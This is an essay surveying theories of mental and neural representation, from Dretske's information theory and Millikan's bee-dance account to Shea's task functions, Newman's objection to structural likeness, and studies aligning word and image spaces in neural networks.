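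Systematicity is weaker evidence for arbitrary symbols than it seems. Maps are systematic too, because anyone who can draw Barton to the west of Ashby can draw Ashby to the west of Barton. *Systematicity and The Cognition of Structured Domain* argues that any complete scheme of representation can explain systematicity, whether or not it has the structure of a language. Fodor and his allies could object that other schemes explain it only in an unprincipled way, but the paper replies that they can maintain this objection only if they accept that the mind uses several kinds of representation. Negation and similar cases are stronger evidence for symbols, but only for some thoughts. They don't imply that a rat finding its way through a maze, or a person imagining a face, uses sentences.

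### A code that nobody designed

Arbitrary symbols can work without people to set up the rules, and every living cell uses a code of this kind. Cells build proteins by reading strands of RNA, a relative of DNA, three chemical letters at a time. The triplet GCU, for example, makes the cell add an amino acid called alanine. GCU doesn't resemble alanine, but small adaptor molecules link the two. Each adaptor fits certain triplets at one end and carries the corresponding amino acid at the other. Different adaptors would produce a different code, and the code does vary in places. The triplet UGA normally ends a protein, but in human mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan.

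The genetic code is not completely random, however. All sixteen triplets with U in the middle stand for amino acids that tend to repel water, so changing the first or last letter of one of them gives an amino acid with broadly similar properties. The code therefore has some structural resemblance to the chemistry, which makes errors less harmful. A code can be arbitrary in its details and still benefit from giving similar symbols to similar things.

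Hofstadter warned against reading too much into the genetic code. Knowing which amino acid each triplet stands for, he thought, is like knowing how to pronounce the letters of a foreign alphabet without knowing the grammar or the meaning of any word. The growth of an organism also depends on much chemistry that its DNA does not specify. Still, the example shows that something can read a code without interpreting it.

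### Dretske on information

The adaptors tie GCU to alanine, but something else has to tie a mental symbol for apples to apples. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske proposed that it is information. He defined this strictly. Let *r* be a signal and *k* what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* if

P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

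For Dretske, a doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door only if, in the circumstances, nothing else could make it ring. He required certainty because information could otherwise disappear along a chain of signals, even though every link carried it. If the threshold were 95 per cent, for example, one signal might indicate a second with that probability, and the second might indicate some fact equally well, but the first might indicate the fact with a probability of only about 90 per cent, which is below the threshold.

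A signal usually carries far more information than any one belief. A photograph that shows coffee in a cup also shows roughly how much there is and how dark it is, whereas the sentence "there is coffee in the cup" leaves this out. Dretske said that the photograph carries in analog form the information that there is coffee in the cup, and that the sentence carries it in digital form. Engineers call a compact disc digital, but it is analog in Dretske's sense with respect to the fact that a violin is playing, because it carries so much else about the sound. He thought that perception supplies information in analog form, and that forming a belief means extracting one piece of it and discarding the rest.

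Requiring certainty makes error hard to explain, since a signal can't carry the information that something is so when it isn't. Dretske's solution was a learning period. Suppose a child learns to recognise robins, and during the lessons a certain inner state comes to occur only when there is information that a robin is present. The state then means "robin", so if a sparrow triggers it a year later, the child has made a mistake.

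Fodor objected that nothing in nature marks the end of the lessons. If a sparrow had appeared during them, it would have triggered the state as well, so the child may have been learning to respond to robins or sparrows all along. This is the disjunction problem again. Fodor's own solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), was that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones, and not the other way round. On a dark night, a horse may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make people think "cow". Cows would still do so even if horses never did. This works well for the example, but critics ask what makes the dependence run in that direction, if not the fact that the symbol already means cow.

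### Decoding in neural populations

Neuroscientists also talk about codes and information, often without saying exactly what they mean. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Luis Favela wonders whether they know what they mean by the term. Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson gave an unusually precise account in *Neural Engineering* (2003). They described neural representation with two rules, one for encoding a quantity in the firing of a group of neurons and another for decoding an estimate of it from that firing.

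Suppose an animal's brain tracks the horizontal position of its eyes, *x*, from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). One neuron fires at 50 + 40*x* spikes per second and another at 50 − 40*x*. When *x* is 0.5, the rates are 70 and 30. Subtracting the second rate from the first and dividing by 80 decodes the position, 0.5. Real neurons are noisy, and their firing rates rarely change linearly with *x*, so Eliasmith and Anderson used large groups. They estimated *x* as a weighted sum of the firing rates, choosing the weights that minimized the average squared error. With more neurons, the random errors tend to cancel out.

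The brain doesn't have to record the answer 0.5 anywhere. For a third neuron to fire faster as the eyes turn right, it only needs an excitatory connection from the first neuron and an inhibitory one from the second. The decoding weights become part of the strengths of these connections. Different connections from the same two neurons could extract something else, such as a signal for turning the eyes back. This helps explain how a brain could decode its own signals. It also ties the decoding to what later neurons do, whereas a researcher with electrodes could choose weights that nothing in the animal uses.

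### Readout representation

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by recovery alone. Let *h* be a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network, and let *π* be a readout, meaning any procedure that takes such a pattern and returns a signal, such as an image or the name of an object. Then

*h* represents *s* if and only if *π*(*h*) = *s*.

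A pattern represents *s* if the readout recovers *s* from it, no matter what caused the pattern. In the same way, a new compact disc and a slightly scratched copy hold the same song.

A state can be in error because its cause does not fix its content. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout, and the activity misrepresents the rope because the report differs from the true category. The definition of error also requires that the system and its readout get at least two different signals right in some cases. Otherwise, a readout that always returned "snake" would make every state represent a snake.

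Dreams fit the definition less neatly. When someone dreams of a dog, the readout returns "dog" although there is no actual stimulus. Taken literally, the definition makes this a misrepresentation, but Onoo and colleagues say that strictly it isn't one. Their verdict seems right, but it relies on a distinction between content and target that the definition leaves out. The dreamer's state has a dog as its content without having the darkened bedroom as its target.

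The experiments used artificial networks, in which researchers can see every activation. To read out a pattern of activations, Onoo and colleagues searched for the input whose activations came closest to it. They took 64 images and 64 texts, added random noise to the resulting activations, and tried to reconstruct the originals. They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no correlation.

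In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could move the activations to a distance of 0.7 and still reconstruct the image to within 0.1. At 0.7 the correlation with the original activations is only 0.3, so the noise has about ten times the variance of the signal. The lower layers of two other image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, gave similar results. Among the language models, they could recover the text almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m at distances of up to 0.7. Recovery from GPT-2 was less accurate, but still well above chance.

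Onoo and colleagues define an input's representation size as the greatest distance from which they can still recover the input. They compared eight images that VGG19 had classified correctly with eight that it had misclassified. The correctly classified images had larger representation sizes, especially in later layers. This is suggestive, but the sample is very small. Images of random noise had a size of zero in every layer. The reconstruction method may partly explain this, because the one used in the main image experiments suppresses fine random detail, which is all that noise images contain.

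Redundancy is the most likely explanation of the robustness. Onoo and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation of 100 neurons that respond to different positions along a line. A hundred firing rates are far more than are needed to specify one position, so noise can change many of them without making a different position the best match. Check bytes protect a compact disc in a similar way, and extra neurons play the same role in Eliasmith and Anderson's account.

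The results show that a great deal of information about an input survives in these networks, even after severe disturbance. It is less clear whether the activations represent the input for the network itself, because VGG19 classifies images and never reconstructs them. It was the researchers who searched for a matching input. The definition allows any readout that returns the right kind of signal, which may make representation too easy to find. Readouts can also disagree. In the dream example, the readout can be the dreamer's report or a decoder trained on waking brain activity. If the dreamer reports a dog and the decoder returns a wolf, the same brain state represents a dog under one readout and a wolf under the other, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the dreamer's report.

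## The view that a state represents through the way it is used

Defenders of the use view think a state has content only if a consumer, such as another part of the brain, acts on it. If a dreamer reports a dog and a decoder trained on the dreamer's brain activity returns a wolf, they would choose between the two by asking what the rest of the dreamer's brain does with that activity. A compact disc player also acts on what it reads, so they usually add that the action must serve some purpose of the system, such as finding food, at which the system can succeed or fail.

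### What a bee's dance represents

Ruth Millikan set out the best-known version of the view in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The honeybee's dance illustrates it. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. She runs in a straight line while waggling, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between the run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. After a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical, other bees fly roughly two kilometres, keeping 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

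Millikan explains what the dance represents by starting with the bees that follow it rather than the bee that performs it. The followers are the consumers, and natural selection has shaped their response. Following dances helped the ancestors of today's bees only when there was nectar at the matching place, because otherwise the flight wasted energy. For Millikan, the content of a signal is the condition that had to hold for the consumers' response to do its job in the normal way. This dance therefore represents nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The account also covers dances that no bee has performed before, because selection favoured a general rule for turning runs into flights.

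Past use set the dance's rule, but a dance is correct only if there is nectar at the indicated place now, so it can be wrong. Harald Esch and colleagues produced such errors in an experiment reported in 2001. Bees judge distance by how much scenery streams past them. When the researchers made bees fly to food through a short, narrow tunnel with patterned walls, the bees danced as though they had flown much further, and their followers searched too far away. Millikan avoids the disjunction problem by appealing to past success. Nearby nectar in a tunnel can also cause the dance, but only distant nectar belongs to its content, because only distant nectar explains why flying that far used to succeed.

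A signal can represent something even if it is usually wrong. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and other beavers take cover. The slap could still mean danger if most slaps were false alarms, as long as taking cover evolved because it protected beavers when the danger was real.

A state's consumer does not always clearly determine what the state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Millikan would say that the state that triggers the snap represents food, since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it fed them. Karen Neander, who also appeals to biological function, thought that such states represent something closer to "small, dark and moving", because that is what the animal's visual system can pick out. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that a researcher rolls past it, Millikan's account implies that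 the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food, while Neander's implies that it has represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet is not food.

### Exploiting a correlation or a likeness

Shea also explains content through success, but allows more kinds of success and does not require a separate consumer for each representation. One of his examples is a simple device that moves along a line to a power source. Suppose the source is 8 metres from one end and the device is at 3 metres. One component, *r*, registers the device's position, and another, *t*, stores the position of the source. A third calculates the difference:

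*δ* = *t* − *r* = 8 − 3 = 5.

A fourth component sets the device's velocity in proportion to *δ*, so the device slows as it approaches the source and stops when it arrives. If the device starts at 12 metres, *δ* is −4 and it moves in the opposite direction. At first *t* varies at random, but when the device happens to reach the source and recharge, *t* keeps the value it has at that moment.

In Shea's theory, content depends on a *task function*, an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, in varied circumstances, as the device does when it reaches the source from different starting points. The outcome must also have a history that explains why the system still produces it. That history can involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to an organism's survival. It can also involve deliberate design, though Shea mostly sets that case aside.

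A component *R* of such a system represents a condition *C* if *R* correlates with *C* and this correlation plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task. The role is unmediated if the explanation does not depend on a further correlation between *C* and something else. Suppose a lamp stands at one end of the line, so that *r* correlates with brightness as well as position. The correlation with brightness helps explain the device's success only because brightness correlates with position. The correlation with position explains it directly, so *r* represents position. As a rough test, Shea suggests that making *r* track position more accurately should improve the device's success in reaching the source more than making it track brightness more accurately would.

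By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents a nutritious flying object, because being small and dark matters only if small, dark things are usually food. Some indeterminacy remains, since the component *t* could represent the location of a power source or of somewhere worth reaching. Shea accepts this, which seems reasonable because a more precise content would add a distinction that makes no difference to anything the device does.

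On Shea's theory, a structural resemblance can give states their content, as a correlation can, if it meets three conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among the states, the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the system's task, and the match between the two relations must directly explain how the system performs that task. The animal's states for the four towns therefore represent the distances between them only if some process in the animal compares the states and uses the result, for instance to choose the nearer town. If the animal reacts to each state separately, it doesn't use the match, although each state may still represent its town by correlating with it.

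The likeness and code views can therefore both be right, about different systems or about different parts of one system. The bee's dance combines likeness and code. Straight up on the comb stands for the direction of the sun without resembling it, but wider angles on the comb stand for wider angles outside.

Shea drops the requirement for dedicated consumers because brains rarely divide neatly into parts that produce signals and parts that read them. In the visual system of monkeys, for example, one area sends signals to a motion-sensitive area both directly and through an intermediate area. Shea objects that treating all the earlier activity as one representation, as someone looking for a single consumer might, would hide how the system works out the direction of motion, since the different parts contribute different information.

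In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) argue that theories based on information and biological function count too many states as representations unless they also specify what job a vehicle does. They think that even with this restriction, plants have representations, so the use view, like the likeness view, does not settle what makes a state mental.

### Bickhard's argument from Morse code

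The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that meaning cannot begin with codes. Morse code turns letters into pulses that can travel along a wire, but the pulses only convey what the people at both ends already understand. Nobody could learn what an S is from three short pulses alone. One code can stand for another, but the chain has to end in a state that doesn't get its content from something else. If that last state were also a code, it would have no source of content, and we could say only that it stands for whatever it stands for.

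Mirski and Bickhard, whom the neuroscientist Romain Brette quotes in *Neural coding* (2019), argue that an encoding in the brain would need an interpreter who already knows about the encoding, what it stands for, and how the two are connected. A theory of the mind is supposed to explain that knowledge, so each interpreter would need another one inside it.

The molecules that translate the genetic code are a partial answer to Bickhard's argument, because they link GCU to alanine without knowing anything. Bickhard could reply that this is only chemistry, and that GCU does not mean alanine to the cell. The question is then whether a history of successful use can replace the interpreter. Millikan and Shea think it can. If they are right, Bickhard's argument refutes only the claim that a code has meaning by itself.

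Bickhard thinks that evolutionary history does not determine what a state represents, because the organism has no access to that history. When bees follow a false dance, an observer who knows what dances evolved for can call the dance false, but the bees cannot use that fact. Bickhard wants a theory on which the organism itself can detect its errors. On his account, a state represents by indicating what the organism could do next and what would follow. For example, a state in a frog might indicate that the frog can flick its tongue and eat. If the frog flicks its tongue and catches nothing, the indication was false, and the frog can react to that.

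This account explains how error could guide learning, which is hard to explain by evolutionary history alone. It is less useful for identifying what the error was. A frog's empty mouth shows that something went wrong, but not whether the frog mistook a shadow for a fly or missed a real one.

### Whether the brain uses codes at all

Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, gives three arguments that talk of neural codes is misleading. The first is that what a neuron's firing indicates depends on circumstances that the firing does not record. The second, which is close to Bickhard's, is that codes carry information only by referring to things with known meanings, whereas a perceptual system has to build its knowledge from the relations between what it senses and what it does. The third is that a code suggests a chain of steps from stimulus to response, but spikes are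 timed events in a system whose parts act on one another in loops.

An example from hearing supports the first argument. Animals locate high-pitched sounds partly by comparing their loudness at the two ears, and researchers believed for decades that certain neurons in the brainstem encoded this difference. But those neurons also respond to differences in arrival time, overall loudness and the mix of frequencies. An experimenter can therefore infer the difference in loudness from their firing rate only by holding everything else constant. Brette adds that, according to a 2018 study, the experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells and had missed the ones that send signals to other areas.

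Brette compares the usual picture of neural coding to a bureaucracy in which each official reads a form, fills in another and passes it on. Reading a form does not change it, and it does not matter when the next official reads it. Neurons, by contrast, have to act in time with one another and with a moving body.

Brette quotes replies from several commentators who defended codes. Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is simply the set of rules that neurons follow. Brette answers that heart cells also fire faster when a person runs, and that Schultz and Gava refuse to call this a code for running speed but don't explain what makes it different. Barack and Jaegle pointed out that one-way links between pairs of parts can add up to a system with loops. In response, Brette gives the example of three gears, each meshing with the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three lock,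 which nobody could discover by studying one pair at a time.

Gallistel gives a more specific defence. An insect flying east by the sun has to allow for the sun's position. If the sun's bearing is 150 degrees and the insect wants to fly at 90 degrees, it must keep 60 degrees to the left of the sun. Gallistel concludes that the insect's brain subtracts one angle from the other and so must encode both. Brette objects that the behaviour shows only that the insect acts *as if* it subtracted angles. The objection is fair, but something in the insect has to vary with both the sun's position and the intended course, or it could not keep to that course as the sun moves. The behaviour does not show whether anything in the brain corresponds to each angle separately.

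De-Wit and colleagues conceded that researchers too often study what they themselves can decode from the brain, and proposed studying what the brain can decode instead. Brette rejects this too, because a decoder returns the original message and the brain does not turn its spikes back into loudness or angles. This dispute seems to be largely about the word "decoding". Eliasmith and Anderson's example of eye position showed how later neurons could depend on what earlier ones carry without reconstructing it. Brette's objections about timing and loops are substantive, but they count against a particular picture of how the brain works, not against representation. He accepts that animals represent things. For example, a cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and turn its eyes towards the source after the sound has stopped.

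### Information, format and use

Some of these disputes arise because researchers use the word "representation" for different purposes. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three notions of representation. They call these levels but do not regard the higher ones as better.

| A state represents something if it | This can help to answer | This leaves open |
|---|---|---|
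| carries information about it | How much about an image survives in one layer of a network? | Which of the many things it correlates with is its content? |
| carries useful information in a usable format | How could a system perform this task? | Does the system rely on this state? |
| affects later processing or behaviour | Which state led to this decision or mistake? | What exactly is the state's content, and in what format? |

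Vision shows why the first two notions differ. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, or the brain could never recognise it. But a simple decoder, such as a weighted sum of firing rates, cannot extract the object's identity from them. Later visual areas cannot add information about the image, since processing can only preserve or lose it, but they can put it into a format that a simple decoder can use. Baker and colleagues point out that this explains what the intermediate processing is for.

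Usefulness depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is of no use to a rat looking for the way through, but becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. A state can also be useful and usable without being used. When someone judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the motion, but perhaps only some influence the judgement.

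The three notions also treat error differently. Prism glasses that flip the visual scene make people reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual systems carry as much information about the object's location as before, so the first notion provides no basis for calling this a misrepresentation.

The second notion allows for error by taking a task into account. If cells that normally respond to faces also respond to an electrical outlet, the first notion implies that they represent "a face or an outlet", which is the disjunction problem again. On the second notion, the response to the outlet is a mistake if the cells' task is to identify other people. But the researcher supplies the task, and Baker and colleagues admit that this notion offers no way to settle disagreements about which task is right.

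With the third notion, researchers can trace a mistake to the state that caused it. They can also recognise *misuse*, in which a state carries good information but a later process handles it badly, as may happen with the prism glasses. But showing that a state has effects does not show what it represents. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain controls its snapping, and they still disagree about whether the activity there means "food" or "small moving object". A stroke could also change how the frog snaps, but a stroke is not about prey. The third notion also excludes some states that seem to matter. For example, someone who memorises a foreign sentence by its sound cannot yet use it to understand anyone, but the memorised sentence may help later, as they learn the language.

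Baker and colleagues conclude that explaining how brains work depends little on which of these notions is *really* representation. At a 2024 conference, they informally asked researchers which notion they used when thinking about representations and which they used in publications. The answers varied, but nobody reported using a more demanding notion in publications than in their own thinking.

This tolerance makes sense in a laboratory, where "represents" can mean whatever the experiment can test. It is less useful for explaining how a state could have meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter, because under the first two notions a researcher still has to choose which correlation or task counts. Baker and colleagues say that a system might satisfy all three notions without having a mind.

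### Egan's view that content is a gloss

Egan thinks that scientists always choose contents for their own purposes. In the discussion that Middlebrooks hosted, she gave the example of grasping a coffee cup without knocking it over. People can succeed or fail at this, but the processes that neuroscientists find are simply causes and effects. Describing one of these processes as representing the cup's position lets scientists connect it to the success or failure they want to explain. The description also picks out the part of a complicated causal process that matters for the task. People who study digestion have no such need, and Egan thinks this is why they do not talk about representations.

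Edouard Machery objected that neuroscientists do not treat "represents" as another way of describing causes. He and Favela had surveyed about 800 researchers, who readily agreed that brain activity responds to a stimulus but were much less sure that it represents one. This is a problem for Egan, but it gives her opponents little support, because the same researchers were very reluctant to say that brain activity ever misrepresents anything. Content, as philosophers understand it, depends largely on the possibility of error.

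Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to refute Egan using Egan's own criteria. Egan holds that content belongs to a scientific theory, rather than just to its presentation, only if it passes two tests. Scientists must use content to tell one kind of state from another, and a natural relation, not convenience, must determine what the content is. She thinks that in practice scientists tell states apart by the mathematical functions the states compute.

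Heemskerk's counterexample is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. Each cell in effect multiplied these numbers by its own weights and added up the results. Cells in one region responded mostly to shape, and cells in another mostly to appearance. Both kinds performed the same sort of calculation, so Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao must have distinguished them by what they represented.

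Egan could reply that different weights define different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has its particular weights. The weights reflect the features of faces to which the cell responds.

For the natural relation, Heemskerk proposes that a state's content is limited by what the system can detect and what its later stages can decode. This limit depends on the animal, not on anyone's convenience. For example, a neuron might fire at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, while every neuron it connects to treats any rate above 50 as 50. A researcher with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the system could not, so the difference is not part of the state's content.

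The argument shows that scientists are not free to assign whatever contents they like, though it is less clear that it establishes content in the full sense. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the cells, but Heemskerk acknowledges that whether the monkey's brain can do something similar needs further testing. A limit on what later cells can decode also does not determine when a cell has misrepresented a face. For that, Heemskerk would probably need something like Shea's task functions. He also concedes part of Egan's case. Chang and Tsao gave "shape" a precise technical definition but never defined "face", so he regards the claim that these cells represent faces as a gloss.

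### An accidental map of London

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the algorithms he thinks the brain runs, doubts that there is an exact relation of aboutness. In his view, a clear case of representation combines several features. An ordinary map of London, for example, has many parts that correspond to parts of the city, came from a process that tends to produce such correspondences, and helps people find their way. A brain's model of the world can have these features too, because the brain learns by predicting its own sensations, and a model that matches the world usually predicts them well. When only some of the features are present, Byrnes would say which ones without deciding whether the case counts as representation, just as biologists can describe a virus in full without deciding whether it is alive.

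A critic challenged Byrnes with the example of a perfect map of London formed by chance, perhaps from spilled ink. The critic thought it obvious that the ink does not represent London, just as a cloud that happens to look like someone is not a portrait. Whether chess is a sport is a borderline question, but the critic did not think this one was. Byrnes replied that they agreed about everything that had happened and disagreed only about a word. The critic also doubted that the features on Byrnes's list were necessary for representation. People can think about whatever is in a closed suitcase without any idea what it looks like, and a diary in a secret code represents the writer's day although it is useless to almost everyone else.

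Theories of content also differ on whether the ink represents London. For Cummins, it immediately represents London and anything else with the same structure. On Millikan's account, it represents nothing because it has no history of use. Shea discusses a similar case, in which the parts of the device on the line come together by chance. Reaching the power source would count as a success only once the device had recharged there and kept going as a result, so a state can acquire content quickly, without a long evolutionary past.

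Byrnes is right that the label makes no difference to what anyone can do with the ink stain. A tourist would reach the Tower of London as easily with it as with a printed map. But if a printed map showed a bridge that London does not have, that would be a mistake. If the stain showed the same bridge, it is hard to see what would make the extra line a mistake, and not just a difference between the stain and the city, until somebody used the stain to get around London.

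## Whether likeness is too easy to find to fix a meaning

It would be an extraordinary accident for an ink stain to share the layout of London if its lines had to lie as the streets do, but not if any relation among its parts could count. Shea remarks that, given a suitable pairing of pebbles with places, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. Defenders of the likeness view therefore need a kind of resemblance that maps have but the pebbles don't.

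### Goodman's objections

Nelson Goodman's first argument against likeness, in *Languages of Art* (1968), is that resemblance and representation have different logical properties. Resemblance is reflexive, because everything resembles itself, and symmetric, because if one thing resembles another, the second resembles the first. Representation is usually neither. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington represents the duke, but it doesn't represent itself, and the duke doesn't represent the portrait. Even very close resemblance isn't enough for representation. Two cars from the same assembly line are almost exactly alike, but neither represents the other.

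Banach argues in *Representing, Similarity, and the Storage of Information* that a yellow disc can stand for the sun, but it shares its colour and shape with every other round yellow thing. To stand for the sun in particular, the disc has to call to mind something about the sun that the disc lacks, such as heat, and Banach thinks this requires an interpreter.

These arguments show that resemblance isn't enough for representation, but resemblance could still be part of it. Sharing half one's genes with someone is also symmetric, yet it is part of being a biological parent, and who produced whom determines which one is the parent.

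Goodman's second objection, in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), is harder to answer. Any two things are alike in some respect, so we learn little from a claim of likeness until someone specifies the respect. At an airport, a bystander may sort the luggage by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, so they will call different bags similar.

Goodman showed that counting shared properties can't establish that a portrait is more like its sitter than like a teapot. If the universe contains only three things, and belonging to any set counts as a property, then any two of the things share exactly two properties, belonging to the pair itself and belonging to the set of all three. With *n* things, the number of shared properties is 2 to the power *n* − 2, and it is the same for every pair. Unless some properties count for more than others, everything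 is equally like everything else.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had raised the same difficulty for structural resemblance in 1928. He was replying to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman answered that someone who knows only the structure of a set of things knows only how many there are.

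The proof is short. Let *W* be a set of things in the world and *S* a relation among them. Let *V* be any set with the same number of members. Pair the members of *V* with those of *W* in any way at all, and call the pairing *f*. Then define a relation *R* on *V*:

*R*(*v*, *v′*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*v′*)) holds.

The pairing is now an isomorphism by the definition of *R*. If *V* has extra members, we can ignore them. So for some relation on *V* to have the structure of *S*, *V* only needs to have enough members.

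Suppose a house has four rooms in a row: a kitchen, a hall, a study and a bedroom, with a door between each room and the next. An animal has four internal states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If we pair them with the rooms in that order, we can let a relation *R* hold between *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *c* and *d*, and *R* matches the doors perfectly. We could also pair *a* with the study, *b* with the kitchen, *c* with the bedroom and *d* with the hall. If we then let *R* hold between *b* and *d*, *d* and *a*, and *a* and *c*, the match is just as good. We can choose an *R* that matches the doors for any of the 24 possible pairings.

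The states match other houses too. Four rooms make six pairs, and each pair either has a connecting door or doesn't, so there are 64 possible plans. Each plan matches some relation among the same four states.

Russell wrote back to concede the point and said he was ashamed not to have noticed it. He added that he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had assumed that perceptions share a space and time with the things that cause them.

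### What physical relations rule out

As with the compact disc, the match is guaranteed only because we define *R* after choosing the pairing. Suppose instead that *R* must be a physical relation fixed in advance, such as one state's tendency to set off another. In the animal, *a* and *b* set each other off, as do *b* and *c*, and *c* and *d*, but no other pair does. Only two of the 24 pairings now preserve the structure, one for each direction along the row of rooms.

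The match could also have failed. There are 64 possible patterns of connection among four states, and only 12 form a row. If every pattern were equally likely, the states would match the house about 19 per cent of the time. The match is weak evidence of a special connection with the house, but it is no longer trivial.

Symmetry limits how far structure can settle what states stand for. Suppose eight states stand for eight compass directions, and each state triggers its two neighbours in a ring. There are 40,320 ways to pair the states with the directions, and 16 of them match neighbouring states with neighbouring directions. Any of the eight states could stand for north, and the rest could run clockwise or anticlockwise from there. Learning what one state stands for reduces the 16 pairings to two. Learning a second leaves only one, unless the second direction is opposite the first.

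Uneven distances can remove the ambiguity altogether. The six distances among Barton, Ashby, Colby and Denton were all different, so only one way of matching the states to the towns preserves them. The same would be true of eight landmarks if all 28 distances between them differed.

| What the pairing has to preserve | Possible pairings | Pairings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Doors between four rooms, matched by any relation we care to define | 24 | 24 |
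| Doors between four rooms in a row, matched by one fixed relation | 24 | 2 |
| Neighbours in a ring of eight directions | 40,320 | 16 |
| Distances among the four towns | 24 | 1 |

Even in the last row, the pairing is unique only because we already had a list of four towns. The states would equally match any other four towns with the same layout, or even four smells that differed in the same proportions. Structure can show which state goes with which town, but something else has to make the states about those towns.

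### Natural relations, causes and use

One reply to Newman is to count only *natural* relations, which reflect real similarities and differences in the world rather than arbitrary lists of pairs. David Lewis defended a distinction of this kind in the 1980s. This is still purely a likeness theory, because resemblance alone fixes meaning. But it allows too many matches, since anything that comes in an order, from cool to hot or from light to heavy, matches anything else that does. Shea thinks it is also too demanding. For example, a shopkeeper can mentally rank banknotes by value, although "is worth more than" is hardly a natural relation between pieces of paper.

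A second reply adds causal contact to likeness, much as Russell did. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, proposes that a state's causal history determines what it refers to, while its structural relations determine what it represents about that thing. This also answers Goodman's point about symmetry, because causation runs in one direction. The animal's contact with the rooms produced its states, but those states did not produce the rooms. However, the old problems about causes return, such as why a state refers to the room and not to the light reflected from its walls.

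Shea's own condition, that the system must exploit the match, rules out most accidental resemblances. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could define a matching order among the three calls. But a vervet responds to each call separately, so this order makes no difference to it.

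In some cases use replaces likeness in fixing meaning, but in others likeness still plays a part. Shea describes a list of names on which, by stipulation, larger type stands for a taller person. The sizes of the names match the heights of the people, but the stipulation gives the sizes their meaning. Nobody stipulated what the cells in a rat's hippocampus stand for, and the rat finds short routes because cells for nearby places activate one another. The rat's use of the cells determines which resemblance matters, but the resemblance is still part of what gives them their content. In such cases, Shea's theory is partly a likeness theory.

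### Matching words with pictures

Whether structure can identify contents in practice depends on how distinctive real structures are. Few other structures closely resemble the street plan of a real city, but many things are arranged in a ring.

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested this with concepts. They used a model that places words in a space according to which words occur together in web text, so that "cat" lies near "dog". They built a second space in the same way from the objects that appear together in about nine million photographs. For any pairing of words with pictured objects, they measured how well the similarities in one space agreed with those in the other. Computing this score doesn't require knowing which pairs are right.

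With only 10 concepts, the score was a poor guide to accuracy, and the correlation between the two was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. In a larger system, each concept has more relations to others, which makes its position more distinctive. Mistakenly swapping two concepts from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score by 0.16 per cent on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31 per cent.

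There are three reasons for caution. Annotators had already labelled the objects in the photographs, so the second space started from human categories, though a version built from raw pixels also aligned fairly well. Roads and Love already knew the right pairing and scored samples of right and wrong ones, instead of searching for it among all the possibilities. With 300 concepts, the number of possible pairings has 615 digits. Some wrong pairings also scored higher than the right one, especially in small systems.

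Others have since carried out the search. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues that matched image networks with language networks without any paired examples. The resulting system put 51.1 per cent of images into the correct category out of ten, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

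*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what we perceive is only the shadow of a more fundamental world. If the hypothesis is right, networks may come to resemble one another because they all resemble the same world.

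The main test of images against text in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the test found the ten others that an image network treated as most similar. It did the same for the picture's caption with a language network, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Language networks that were better at predicting text agreed more with image networks. But the test relied on knowing which caption belonged to which picture, so it measured how similar the two structures were under the right pairing, not whether anyone could have discovered that pairing from the structures.

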